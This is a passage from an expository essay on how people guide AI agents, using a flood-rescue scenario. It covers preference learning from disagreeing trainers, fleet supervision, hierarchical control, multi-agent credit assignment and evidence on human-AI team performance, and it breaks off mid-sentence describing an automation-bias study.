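Asking a question also assumes that the person has an answer. One view is that people usually do, and that better elicitation is enough to help them express their goals, by letting them see more, wait for outcomes and answer small questions at the right moment. Zhou and colleagues' question tree supports this view, since it recovered many requirements that users had not stated at the outset.

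But those simulated users worked from a finished document. The gold model, the shoppers' requirements and the points for coloured balls also fixed the right answer in advance. Researchers need a right answer to score against, so experiments like these can show that elicitation finds existing goals, but not what it does when no goal exists yet.

The opposing view is that people form some goals only while they work. The coordinator may not weigh the dialysis patient against the people on roofs until a plan forces the choice, and the judgement may depend on how long the patient can wait and what the crews are willing to risk. If asked earlier, the coordinator would have given an answer, but perhaps not one they would stand by. Researchers could test this by asking people about the same tradeoff twice, hours apart and in different words. If the answers depended mainly on the wording, the questions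 would be helping to create the goal, and the program would have the kind of influence over its user that Carroll and colleagues warn about.

Elicitation can probably supply much of the information a flood program needs, such as whether boats may travel after dark. It seems weakest on the few tradeoffs that make the decision hard. For those, the program would do better to treat each answer as provisional and favour plans that can still change. If two plans look equally good at noon but one holds three boats back until two o'clock, the program would favour that one, so that the coordinator can send the boats wherever they seem most needed at two.

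## How can one system learn from many people who disagree?

A real flood response would have more than one trainer. District chiefs, boat crews and a hospital liaison all know things the coordinator doesn't, and several shifts of coordinators may guide the same program. Suppose five of these people compare two plans. Three choose plan A, which sends most of the boats to the hospital, and two choose plan B, which sends most of them to the farms. The right lesson for the program depends on why they disagree.

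### Error, knowledge and values

Someone who chose plan B may have misread the map, or they may know that the road to the hospital has reopened, so ambulances can collect the patients. They may also have the same information as everyone else but believe that the farm families should come first.

Most methods treat people's answers as if they all came from one person. This is reasonable when people differ only through random error, which tends to cancel out. If five people each independently have a 70 percent chance of choosing the better plan, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But if only one person knows something about the road that affects which plan is better, asking more people who don't know it will make the wrong plan look more popular. And if people want different things, there is no correct answer for the majority to choose.

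A coordinator could often tell these cases apart by asking again. People who made a careless mistake will probably change their answer, and people who lacked a fact may change theirs once they hear it. If people still disagree after both steps, they probably disagree about values, although some people repeat their mistakes and others draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

### Six against four

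Suppose ten district representatives train the program. For six of them, plan A is 1 point better than plan B, because help arrives slightly sooner. For the other four it is 5 points worse, because the boats won't reach their farms before dark. Everyone answers without error, so 60 percent of the answers favour plan A. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula learns the gap

R(A) − R(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

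and the program chooses plan A. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. Collecting more answers would not help, because each one records which plan a person prefers and not by how much.

Oddly, the program would do better if people sometimes made mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the six would choose plan A only 73 percent of the time, since they have little at stake, while the four would almost never choose it. Plan A would then get 44 percent of the answers and lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how far one can rely on this effect. Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough to guarantee that the better plan wins. If the six gained 3 points instead of 1, plan A would still be worse on average, by 0.2 points, yet it would win 57 percent of the noisy answers.

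Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value that a method achieves. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, the worst case for any method is at least

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where every option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best and worst possible options gets it right 99.3 percent of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5. Even the best method can therefore end up with only 40 percent of the achievable value. For large β, the worst case for the usual reward-model method is at least about twice as bad as that. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how much value a typical system loses.

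### Preference learning as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a pooled reward model learns when its data leave out something that affects people's answers. This missing information, called hidden context, may be who is answering, a fact that only some people know, or a passing lapse of attention.

A model trained on pooled comparisons from people who differ in hidden ways provably ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, with every pair compared equally often. If the hidden differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option, this ranking generally matches the ranking by average value, which supports pooling when people disagree only through simple error. However, no method that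 uses only such comparisons can recover the ranking by average value in every case.

Borda counts can also give strange results. Suppose the program adds plan C, which keeps most boats in reserve. The six representatives rank the plans A, B, C, and the four rank them B, C, A.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
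| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plan A beats each of the others head-to-head, but plan B now has the highest learned reward. Although plan B is better on average in this example, it won only because the program added a plan that nobody ranks first. The six could reverse the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that trainers may have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more broadly that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a voting rule, even if its designer never thought about voting.

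To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of values for each option. In one version, it gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that someone prefers a to b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

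An r² near 1 means the options themselves explain most of the variation in value. A low r² suggests that value also depends on something missing from the data.

One test of the method used comparisons of chatbot answers. In half of the data, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the first half, 0.77 for the second and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels showing which half each comparison came from. Another test judged each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. The better of two versions of this cautious rule cut that to 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

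However, a low r² does not identify the cause, because careless answers and a serious conflict over the farms can both widen the range. The method also needs comparisons among many options. With only plans A and B, a 60 percent vote could result from a small gap between them and little disagreement, or from a larger gap and much disagreement.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If some trainers make more mistakes than others, the program should give their answers less weight. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this without knowing any of the correct answers. All three work at the Army Research Laboratory, and the last two helped write the SIML agenda. Their method keeps the usual cycle of comparing clips, fitting a reward model and training the agent, but produces each label as follows:

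1. Everyone in the crowd compares every pair of clips, and the program records each answer as +1 or −1.
2. The program calculates how strongly each person's answers vary with each other person's.
3. From this table it derives a weight for each person.
4. It adds up the weighted answers to each pair, and the sign of the total becomes the label.

The second and third steps work because people who make independent mistakes have only one reason to agree more often than chance, which is that they are tracking the same answer. Suppose three people are right 95, 70 and 60 percent of the time, and each side of a comparison is equally likely to be correct. Doubling each accuracy and subtracting 1 gives scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The program can't see these scores, but it can measure the covariance between each pair of people, which equals the product of their scores: 0.36, 0.18 and 0.08. It can then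 recover the first person's score as

√(0.36 × 0.18 / 0.08) = 0.9

For larger groups, the program takes the weights from the leading eigenvector of the covariance table. In this example, the first person's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so the program always follows that person and is right 95 percent of the time. A majority vote would be right about 86 percent of the time.

The same covariances would fit three people who were wrong 95, 70 and 60 percent of the time, so the method must assume that most of the crowd shares a goal and does better than chance. It also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If two district chiefs rely on the same outdated map, they will agree and look reliable.

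Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom made errors 15 to 40 percent of the time. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90 percent of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and were nearly always more accurate than the best individual. The advantage over a majority vote grew as people's error rates became more varied. In one crowd of 15, where weighting reduced labelling errors by about 4 percentage points, agents trained on the weighted labels did better than agents trained on majority-vote labels in all three walking and running tasks. In another crowd, where the weighted and majority-vote labels were about equally accurate, weighting made little difference to the agents' performance. The averages for agent performance leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs.

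The weights can also reveal a minority. In another simulation, 11 people wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs. With 110 people against 40, the program identified both groups on its own and worked out separate labels for each, with an error rate of about 1 percent for the minority and zero for the majority. Once the robot had learned to do both, the two groups gave the same answers and the program could no longer tell them apart. The method therefore detects disagreement only about behaviour people have seen. A flood program might find no sign of a minority while it had enough boats for everyone, and detect one only when boats ran short.

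A negative weight is also a strange way to treat people with a different goal, because the program then counts their votes for the opposite side. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses negative weights deliberately. It adds a trust value α for each person to the Bradley-Terry formula and learns it together with the reward. This value works like the β that Agnihotri and colleagues use for a person's competence, but it can be negative. If the rewards of two plans differ by 1, someone with α = −1 chooses the better plan only 27 percent of the time. With this method, people no longer have to compare the same pairs.

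In one simulated robot-arm task where one of four experts tended to prefer the worse behaviour, the method reached about 85 percent success, while ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. But training starts with equal trust in everyone, so the reward first moves towards whichever side has more people. With three reliable experts and one adversary, the program learned the right goal in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it learned the wrong goal every time. The formula does not distinguish an adversary from an honest person with the opposite priorities, so a farm representative outnumbered by town representatives could have their preferences reversed.

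### Three psychiatrists

These simulations rely on the researchers knowing the correct answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied a case where even qualified experts may not agree on the answer. After a 90-minute session practising and discussing the ratings, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales.

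They agreed poorly on all eight scales, with values from 0.09 to 0.30 on a common measure of agreement where anything under 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on those about attention disorders, which is worrying because mistakes about suicidal thoughts are more dangerous.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, and interviews helped explain why. One psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be offering therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The average of 3 matches neither standard, and more ratings from the same two people would only make that average more precise.

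Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews support this for disagreement about the chatbot's limits, but three people can't show how common such differences are. The line between values and knowledge is also less clear than they suggest. The stricter psychiatrist argued that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or who else they can turn to, which is partly a claim about risk that evidence could test. The paper describes the direction of the harm scales inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which psychiatrist considered the responses most dangerous.

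### The Army's list of gaps

Madison and colleagues list several problems that methods for learning from groups had not solved by 2024. Newer work has made some progress on live feedback. Older methods often assumed that all the data arrived in advance, whereas Crowd-PrefRL collects new answers as the agent learns. But its simulated people answer immediately, and the voting in Pref-GUIDE used recorded feedback, so these experiments don't show what happens when, for example, half the answers arrive after the plan has changed.

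Learning is harder when trainers come and go. Crowd-PrefRL needs everyone to answer every question. The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues avoid this requirement, but a program needs a record of someone's answers before it can estimate how reliable that person is. If two people each give one answer an hour for a 12-hour shift, the program's estimate of how often they agree will have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one by the end of the shift.

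When staff rotate, the program could retain the hospital liaison's expertise by storing a reward model of her and letting it vote after she leaves. This would preserve some of her knowledge, but it would also preserve her priorities, even though someone else is now responsible. It would be better to save the facts she supplied, such as which wards flood first, and stop counting her vote when her shift ends.

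People may also want to guide the system in different ways. A crew chief might correct a route while headquarters issues an instruction and a district chief compares two plans. Crowd-PrefRL and the trust method accept only comparisons. Metz and colleagues showed that a reward model can combine several kinds of feedback, but they did not also estimate each person's reliability in their experiments. An instruction from headquarters may also be an order, which the program should not treat as one more vote.

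The most serious gap may be in handling critical information that only a minority holds. Suppose one crew chief out of 15 has seen that the northern channel is blocked. Crowd-PrefRL gives her a single weight for all questions, so her usual record determines her influence even on the one question where she knows more than everyone else. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out in *The Expertise Problem* that reliability depends on both the person and the part of the task. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

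Another approach is to choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that decide when to ask a question and which teacher should answer it. The algorithms outperformed simpler methods in proof-of-concept applications to recommending papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines. According to an earlier version of the paper, the method estimates how reliable each teacher is and weighs the value of an answer against its cost. A flood program could use this method to send questions about channels to boat crews. But the crew chief may be the only person who knows that the channel is in question, in which case the program would have no reason to ask about it. She needs a way to report this without being asked. The program should then tell the other 14 people and ask them again, instead of counting her as one vote against them.

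### Whose judgement prevails?

Sharing facts will not settle every disagreement. Someone has to choose a rule for settling the rest, and different rules give different answers. Among the ten representatives, plan A wins a majority vote, but plan B has the higher average score. If choosing plan A over plan B cost only one representative 5 points and gained the other nine 1 point each, plan A would also have the higher average, by 0.4, but a rule that protects whoever would lose most would still favour plan B.

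An algorithm can apply any of these rules, but it can't determine from the votes which one is right. Testing which rule leads to better outcomes would require a measure of a good outcome, and that is what people disagree about. Using the average also requires deciding that 5 points mean the same to a farm family as to a town resident, and dealing with representatives who exaggerate. Somebody also has to decide who gets to be a trainer.

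Military organisations partly resolve disagreement through authority and responsibility, which Madison and colleagues count among the key elements of command. The commander's judgement prevails on priorities because the commander has the authority and must answer for the result. But on a question of fact, such as whether the channel is open, the crew chief who has seen it should count for more than a general who hasn't.

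The flood coordinator's authority may be less clear, especially over boats that neighbouring towns have lent. Before the flood season, the towns and the coordinator's superiors could agree on who sets priorities and on a minimum level of help that no district can lose through a vote. The program could then apply that agreement. If four representatives still objected to plan A, the program would show the coordinator their reasons before the boats left.

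## Can a few people guide many agents, at several levels and under time pressure?

A person who guides many agents may not have enough attention for all of them. Suppose the flood program runs 50 self-steering boats, and each needs a person's help 4 percent of the time. On average, two boats need help at once. One supervisor can help only one of them, so the queue keeps growing. Two supervisors could just meet the average demand, with no time to spare. Even with three, more than three boats would need help at once about 14 percent of the time, assuming that boats get into trouble independently. In a flood they often won't, because one broken levee can endanger 20 boats together.

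One approach is to reduce how much help each agent needs. The automatic helper built by Lin and colleagues cut a person's share of control from 54 percent to 0.77 percent. By simple division, that would let one person guide about 130 robots instead of only one. But the group tested only one robot at a time, with somebody on hand to stop it.

### Who gets help first?

Companies such as Amazon and Waymo have remote staff who take over when a robot gets stuck. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to assign such staff to robots that are still learning, a setting it calls interactive fleet learning. The robots all follow the same policy, but each works on its own task. When a person steers one robot, the recording becomes training data for all of them, so the choice of which robot to help also affects what the fleet learns.

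At every time step, their method, Fleet-DAgger, works as follows:

1. It gives each robot a priority score that depends on the robot's situation and the current policy.
2. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.
3. After that, they stay only if the robot's priority is still high.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score among those without a helper.
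5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The group's preferred scoring rule puts stuck robots first, then robots with high policy uncertainty, then robots likely to get stuck soon. For an initial period it ignores the stuck robots, because steering a robot produces training data and freeing one that will soon get stuck again does not. The order would need to change for a flood, where a boat drifting towards a weir with six passengers aboard should come before an empty one stuck on a mudbank.

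Hoque and colleagues measure success by the return on human effort:

(M / N) · total reward / (1 + total human time)

Here M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots that complete 2,000 tasks, worth one point each, with 199 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 200, or 1. With 99 units of help, it would be 2. But a fleet that completed only 200 tasks with no help would score 20, so the measure makes sense only alongside the number of tasks completed, which the group also reports. It also leaves out the time people spend watching or waiting.

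In simulation, 10 supervisors oversaw 100 robots learning to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, or turn a cube in one hand. The supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks. The preferred rule completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three cases, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. Its lead was smaller for the cube, perhaps because a robot that could not yet do the task would drop the cube again after getting it back.

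In the only test with people, two people supervised four robot arms, each pushing a small block to a target. The preferred rule again performed best, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest the margin was small partly because people may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the policy learns to be uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

A team of two people and four robots is also much smaller than one of 10 people and 100 robots. The group's model assumes that supervisors are equally skilled, always know what every robot is doing, and can switch between robots instantly. If helping a boat takes two minutes and working out its situation takes another minute, a flood supervisor can help a third fewer boats than the model predicts.

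### One score for a whole team

Rescue boats affect one another, unlike the robots in Fleet-DAgger. The value of sending a boat to the hospital depends on how many others are going there. If each of the 12 boats has a different crew and equipment, the number of possible assignments rises from 1,820 to about 244 million. Each agent also learns while the others are changing, so behavior that worked earlier may stop working. Madison and colleagues note that algorithms for teams often become too slow as the number of agents grows, or cannot adapt when agents join or leave.

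Feedback on a team is also harder to use. Suppose the coordinator gives the ten o'clock assignment 4 out of 10 because one boat took the only medic away from the hospital. The other 11 boats did well, but the score doesn't show which boat was at fault. If the program lowers its rating of all 12 actions, it penalises 11 good ones.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One remedy is to estimate how the score would have changed if a single agent had acted differently:

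credit for boat i = R(actual plan) − R(same plan with a different action for boat i)

If the reward model predicts a score of 4 for the actual plan and 7 for one in which the medic's boat stays at the hospital, that boat's credit is 4 − 7 = −3. If it predicts 3 for a plan in which another boat is moved, that boat's credit is +1. The calculation uses predictions for plans that nobody has rated, so any errors in those predictions also affect the credit.

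The same problem arises in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that equal credit gives a decisive message the same weight as a routine one. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a simpler rule than the formula above, based on whether each assistant's report was helpful, harmful or neutral. The rule doesn't penalise a helpful report when the team fails or reward a harmful one when the team succeeds, and it gives a neutral report the team's result. These judgements are automatic, so the experiments don't show whether a person could supply them.

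A person who comments in words can simply name the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, used such comments to train three simulated cooks to make a salad together in a version of the game Overcooked. Each cook could see only the nearby squares of the kitchen. After every 5,000 practice games, training paused so that a person could watch a recording and comment. A language model then divided the comment into instructions for individual cooks and turned each one into a reward by filling in a template. If the comment was that the red chef should fetch the onion, the red chef's new reward was

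−(distance between the red chef and the onion)

By itself, this would teach the chef to stand beside the onion forever, so the program combined it with the task's own reward. Older comments gradually lost weight. The newest comment gained weight if the team did better at the original task after the next round of practice, and lost weight otherwise.

M3HF beat methods without human feedback in all three kitchen layouts and with both recipes, and it needed at most five rounds of comments. In one of the harder tests, it earned an average of 102.7 points, compared with 68.7 when the researchers stopped adjusting weights according to performance and 43.1 when they allowed feedback only at the start. Elsewhere in the paper, M3HF earned 164.8 on the same task, so the ranking of the three versions is more reliable than the size of the gains.

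Wang and colleagues also claim that the method withstands poor feedback. They tested this by falsely commenting that the cooks had succeeded and had nothing to improve. The cooks did slightly worse than with no feedback, but such comments give the program almost nothing to act on. Telling all three cooks to fetch the same onion would be a harder test. The protection against bad advice also depends on the game's score, which shows whether the team improved, and the flood has no such score.

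One supervisor might cover many more teams if a model could write the comments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown the same recordings, but its advice was vague, such as to improve coordination, and helped very little. That model is now old, but *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) also found that a model could not replace the person. It studied one-sentence corrections to a single robot, and the person was better than the model at judging when the robot had missed and by how much.

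A coordinator can also save attention by guiding one agent and letting the others adapt to it. Suppose two boats keep meeting in a narrow channel. They can pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right, and once they have settled on a side, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call each arrangement a Nash equilibrium. If the coordinator wants both boats to keep right, telling one of them may be enough, because the other will learn to match it.

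Liu, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They give one chosen agent an extra goal and train a small additional policy that steers the agent's decisions towards whichever equilibrium also meets that goal. They tested the method in simple simulated worlds and the cooperative card game Hanabi. It relies on the chosen agent's influence over the others, so a boat in the east could not guide northern boats that never meet it.

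### Guidance at different levels

Organisations save attention by delegating. A regional headquarters sets priorities and leaves the steering to the crews. Hierarchical learning divides an agent in a similar way. An upper policy looks at the situation s and picks a subgoal g, and a lower policy picks actions to reach it:

g = π_upper(s), a = π_lower(s, g)

The upper policy usually decides less often than the lower one. If a boat adjusts its heading every 10 seconds and gets a new subgoal every 10 minutes, one subgoal covers 60 adjustments. A person who corrects the subgoal may therefore avoid dozens of steering corrections.

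A household robot from the company Physical Intelligence shows how this works. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, gave it an upper model that reads camera images and a person's words and writes a short command. A lower model turns the command and the images into movements. The upper model writes a new command every second, or as soon as the person speaks. These are examples of what people could say at different levels, though the robot's upper model normally issues the last two kinds of command itself:

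| Level | To the robot | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Make me a vegetarian sandwich" | "Evacuate the hospital first" |
| Subtask | "Pick up one slice of bread" | "Boat 4, fetch the medic from the pier" |
| Movement | "Move the right arm to the left" | "Keep left of the bridge" |

If the robot is clearing a table and someone says "that's not trash", the upper model can infer from the images that the person means the bowl in the gripper, and it sends the robot a command to put the bowl down. To train the model to respond to such remarks, Shi and colleagues cut recorded demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds, then used another model to generate remarks a user might have made just before each skill.

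Hi Robot was tested on real robots that cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the person's request. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40 percent higher than that of a version with GPT-4o as the upper model. A robot without an upper level ignored remarks people made during the task.

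In another comparison, an expert replaced the upper model and typed the commands. The lower model then made almost no errors, so most of the system's failures came from choosing the wrong subtask, and human guidance would have helped most with that choice. But an expert who is typing commands can look after only one robot. The upper model also received no direct information about how well the lower one was doing. A headquarters with the same weakness might send a crew its second job even though the boat had never reached the first.

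*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later robot model from the same company. A person can take the upper model's place and talk the robot through a new task one step at a time, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The recorded instructions then train an upper policy to give the same kind of instructions without the person. If this worked for boats, a coordinator could coach one crew's boat through a hospital evacuation and later use the trained policy for others.

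In 2024, Madison and colleagues wrote that studies of hierarchical learning typically had only two levels, and that people gave feedback at only one of them. Two levels still seem typical. Hi Robot has two, and *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) lists its two-level structure among its limitations. According to *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), most systems of this kind link the levels with a single type of command.

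The second point needs qualifying. In π0.7, a person can set both the overall task and the next subtask. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes corrections that change a robot's plan and others that adjust a movement already under way. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), a remark about one movement can become a general rule. If a person complains that the robot hit the table, the program may store a rule to keep a safe height above it, which it can then apply to other tasks.

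These are advances in guiding a single robot. The Army group wants different people to guide different levels at the same time, and their guidance may conflict. For example, headquarters might order the hospital evacuated by the northern channel while a crew chief reports that the channel is blocked. The system should change the route but keep the goal, and it should tell headquarters why. The Hi Robot experiments did not test such a conflict, because one user's request governed both levels.

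### When agents cannot ask

Guidance is useful only if it reaches the agent, and Madison and colleagues expect military radio links to be jammed, weak or intermittent. They found that earlier planning methods handled simpler restrictions, in which agents could share only certain predictions, contact depended only on distance, or messages arrived late.

An agent that has lost contact can keep following its last order, which is safer if the order included a reason and an expiry time. It can also try to predict what the others will do. Suppose two boats lose contact near two farms, with six people on one roof and three on the other. Either boat can carry everyone from one farm. If both crews go to the larger farm, they rescue six people. If each crew chooses a farm by tossing a coin, they rescue 6.75 on average. If they agreed in advance that the northern boat would take the larger farm, they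 rescue all nine.

The agreement fails if the northern boat's engine stops and the southern crew doesn't know. A backup rule would help. The southern boat could, for example, go on to the larger farm after its first trip unless it sees that the other boat has been there. Somebody has to think of such rules beforehand, or the agents have to learn them by practising with the radio off.

When a communication link works only briefly, agents also have to choose what to send. Madison and colleagues suggest that agents identify the information that would most reduce uncertainty about what others will do. For example, a report that the northern channel is blocked could redirect six boats, while "proceeding as planned" would probably change nothing.

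The experiments above offer little evidence about any of this. M3HF's cooks had to cooperate with a limited view, but only in simulation, and they had practised together for thousands of games. In the Fleet-DAgger experiment, people steered real robot arms over the internet, but the group's model assumes no network delays. Neither experiment tested what the agents would do if they lost contact with people partway through a task.

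### Planning against the clock

A deadline limits the time that people can spend improving a plan. Suppose the quality of each draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the coordinator can always pick the best of those they read. With n drafts, the expected quality of the best one is

100 · n / (n + 1)

One draft gives 50 points on average, two give about 67, three give 75, four give 80 and five give 83. Each extra draft adds less than the one before. If reading a draft takes two minutes and each minute of delay subtracts 2 points, another draft is worthwhile only if it adds more than 4 points, so the program should show four. If a levee breaks and each minute subtracts 5 points, another draft must add more than 10, so the program should show two.

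A real system would have to estimate the cost of delay, and a hurried coordinator might not pick the best draft. Madison and colleagues suggest that, besides running fewer simulations and asking simpler questions, the program could choose whether to show predictable plans or riskier ones with more to gain. They report that most existing methods with time or query limits involved no people or let people respond in only one way, and that many used the limit only to decide when to stop. Their proposal to adjust the simulations, questions and choice of plans together is a research goal that has not been tested experimentally.

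Hierarchical systems already save computing time, but they would not shorten the time a coordinator needs to read a plan. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HiRT, in which a large, slow model guides a small, fast one, so the robot can react while the large model is still working. This raised the robot's success rate on tasks in changing conditions from 48 to 75 percent.

Another way to save time is to model less of the world in detail, which Madison and colleagues call scaling the problem sphere. Suppose each of the five districts covers 100 square kilometres. A flood simulation that divides them all into squares 10 metres wide has five million squares to update. If the urgent decisions concern only the eastern district, the program could keep the small squares there and use 100-metre squares elsewhere. This would reduce the total to 1.04 million squares, about a fifth as many, so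 the program could run roughly five times as many simulations before the deadline.

The next emergency could begin in a district the program has stopped modelling closely. A model with 100-metre squares could miss a gap in a levee that would show up with 10-metre squares. The program should therefore show the coordinator which districts it has simplified, and a district chief who sees water coming through a levee should be able to restore the detail at once.

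## Do people and AI systems decide better together than apart?

A person who plans with an AI program can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the program would alone. Suppose a coordinator's own flood plans score 60 points out of 100 on average, the program's score 75, and the plans they make together score 70. The coordinator does 10 points better by working with the program, but the plans would score 5 points higher if the program made them alone.

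A human-AI team shows augmentation if it beats the person working alone, and synergy, or complementarity, if it beats the better of the two working alone. Augmentation may be enough where a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. In other cases, the better of the two could decide alone and do at least as well as a team without synergy.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the review used Hedges' g, which is roughly

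g = (team's average − other average) / standard deviation

If the flood scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the team's g is +0.5 against the coordinator and −0.25 against the program. The real averages were similar, with teams scoring 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

How well teams did depended on the type of task. About 85 percent of the results came from decisions, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Teams fell short of the better member by 0.27 on these tasks. When participants had to create something, such as a text or an image, teams came out 0.19 ahead. That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Flood planning includes both types of task, since it involves drafting plans and choosing one.

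Few of these experiments used generative AI. In 2026, the same three researchers published a new analysis limited to it, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Almost none of the studies overlap with the earlier ones, but the pattern is the same:

| | 2024 review | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments comparing the team with people alone | 106 | 451 |
| Experiments that also tested the AI alone | 106 | 54 |
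| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis makes it less likely that teams fell short only because the AI was old. It doesn't establish whether teams using current models also fall short, because it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish. It also doesn't report the advantage in creation tasks that the 2024 review found.

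AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which full papers to include. The researchers call for larger, independent checks. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20.

The second test is also slightly biased against teams. When people and AI are about equally good, which one scores higher in an experiment is a matter of chance, so comparing the team with the higher score exaggerates the team's shortfall. The results also varied so much between experiments that the averages don't reliably predict how any one team would do.

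### Knowing when to overrule

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Such a team beats the AI only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

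a · (1 − w) + (1 − a) · c

which is higher than a only when

c / w > a / (1 − a)

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or the pair will be right less often than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the person must be at least 19 times as likely.

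Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews they introduced four more mistakes into the AI's answers than they corrected. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help, so they corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 answers.

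The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. In the 2024 review, teams beat their better member by 0.46 when people were stronger alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This fits the explanation, although most of the experiments were not designed to test it. The flood coordinator may be better at judging when to overrule the program about how tired the crews are than about travel times.

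### Relying too much or too little

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject it too readily. Calibrated trust avoids both, but it has to vary by task, because the same program may be reliable at choosing routes and unreliable at choosing hospitals.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came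 from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

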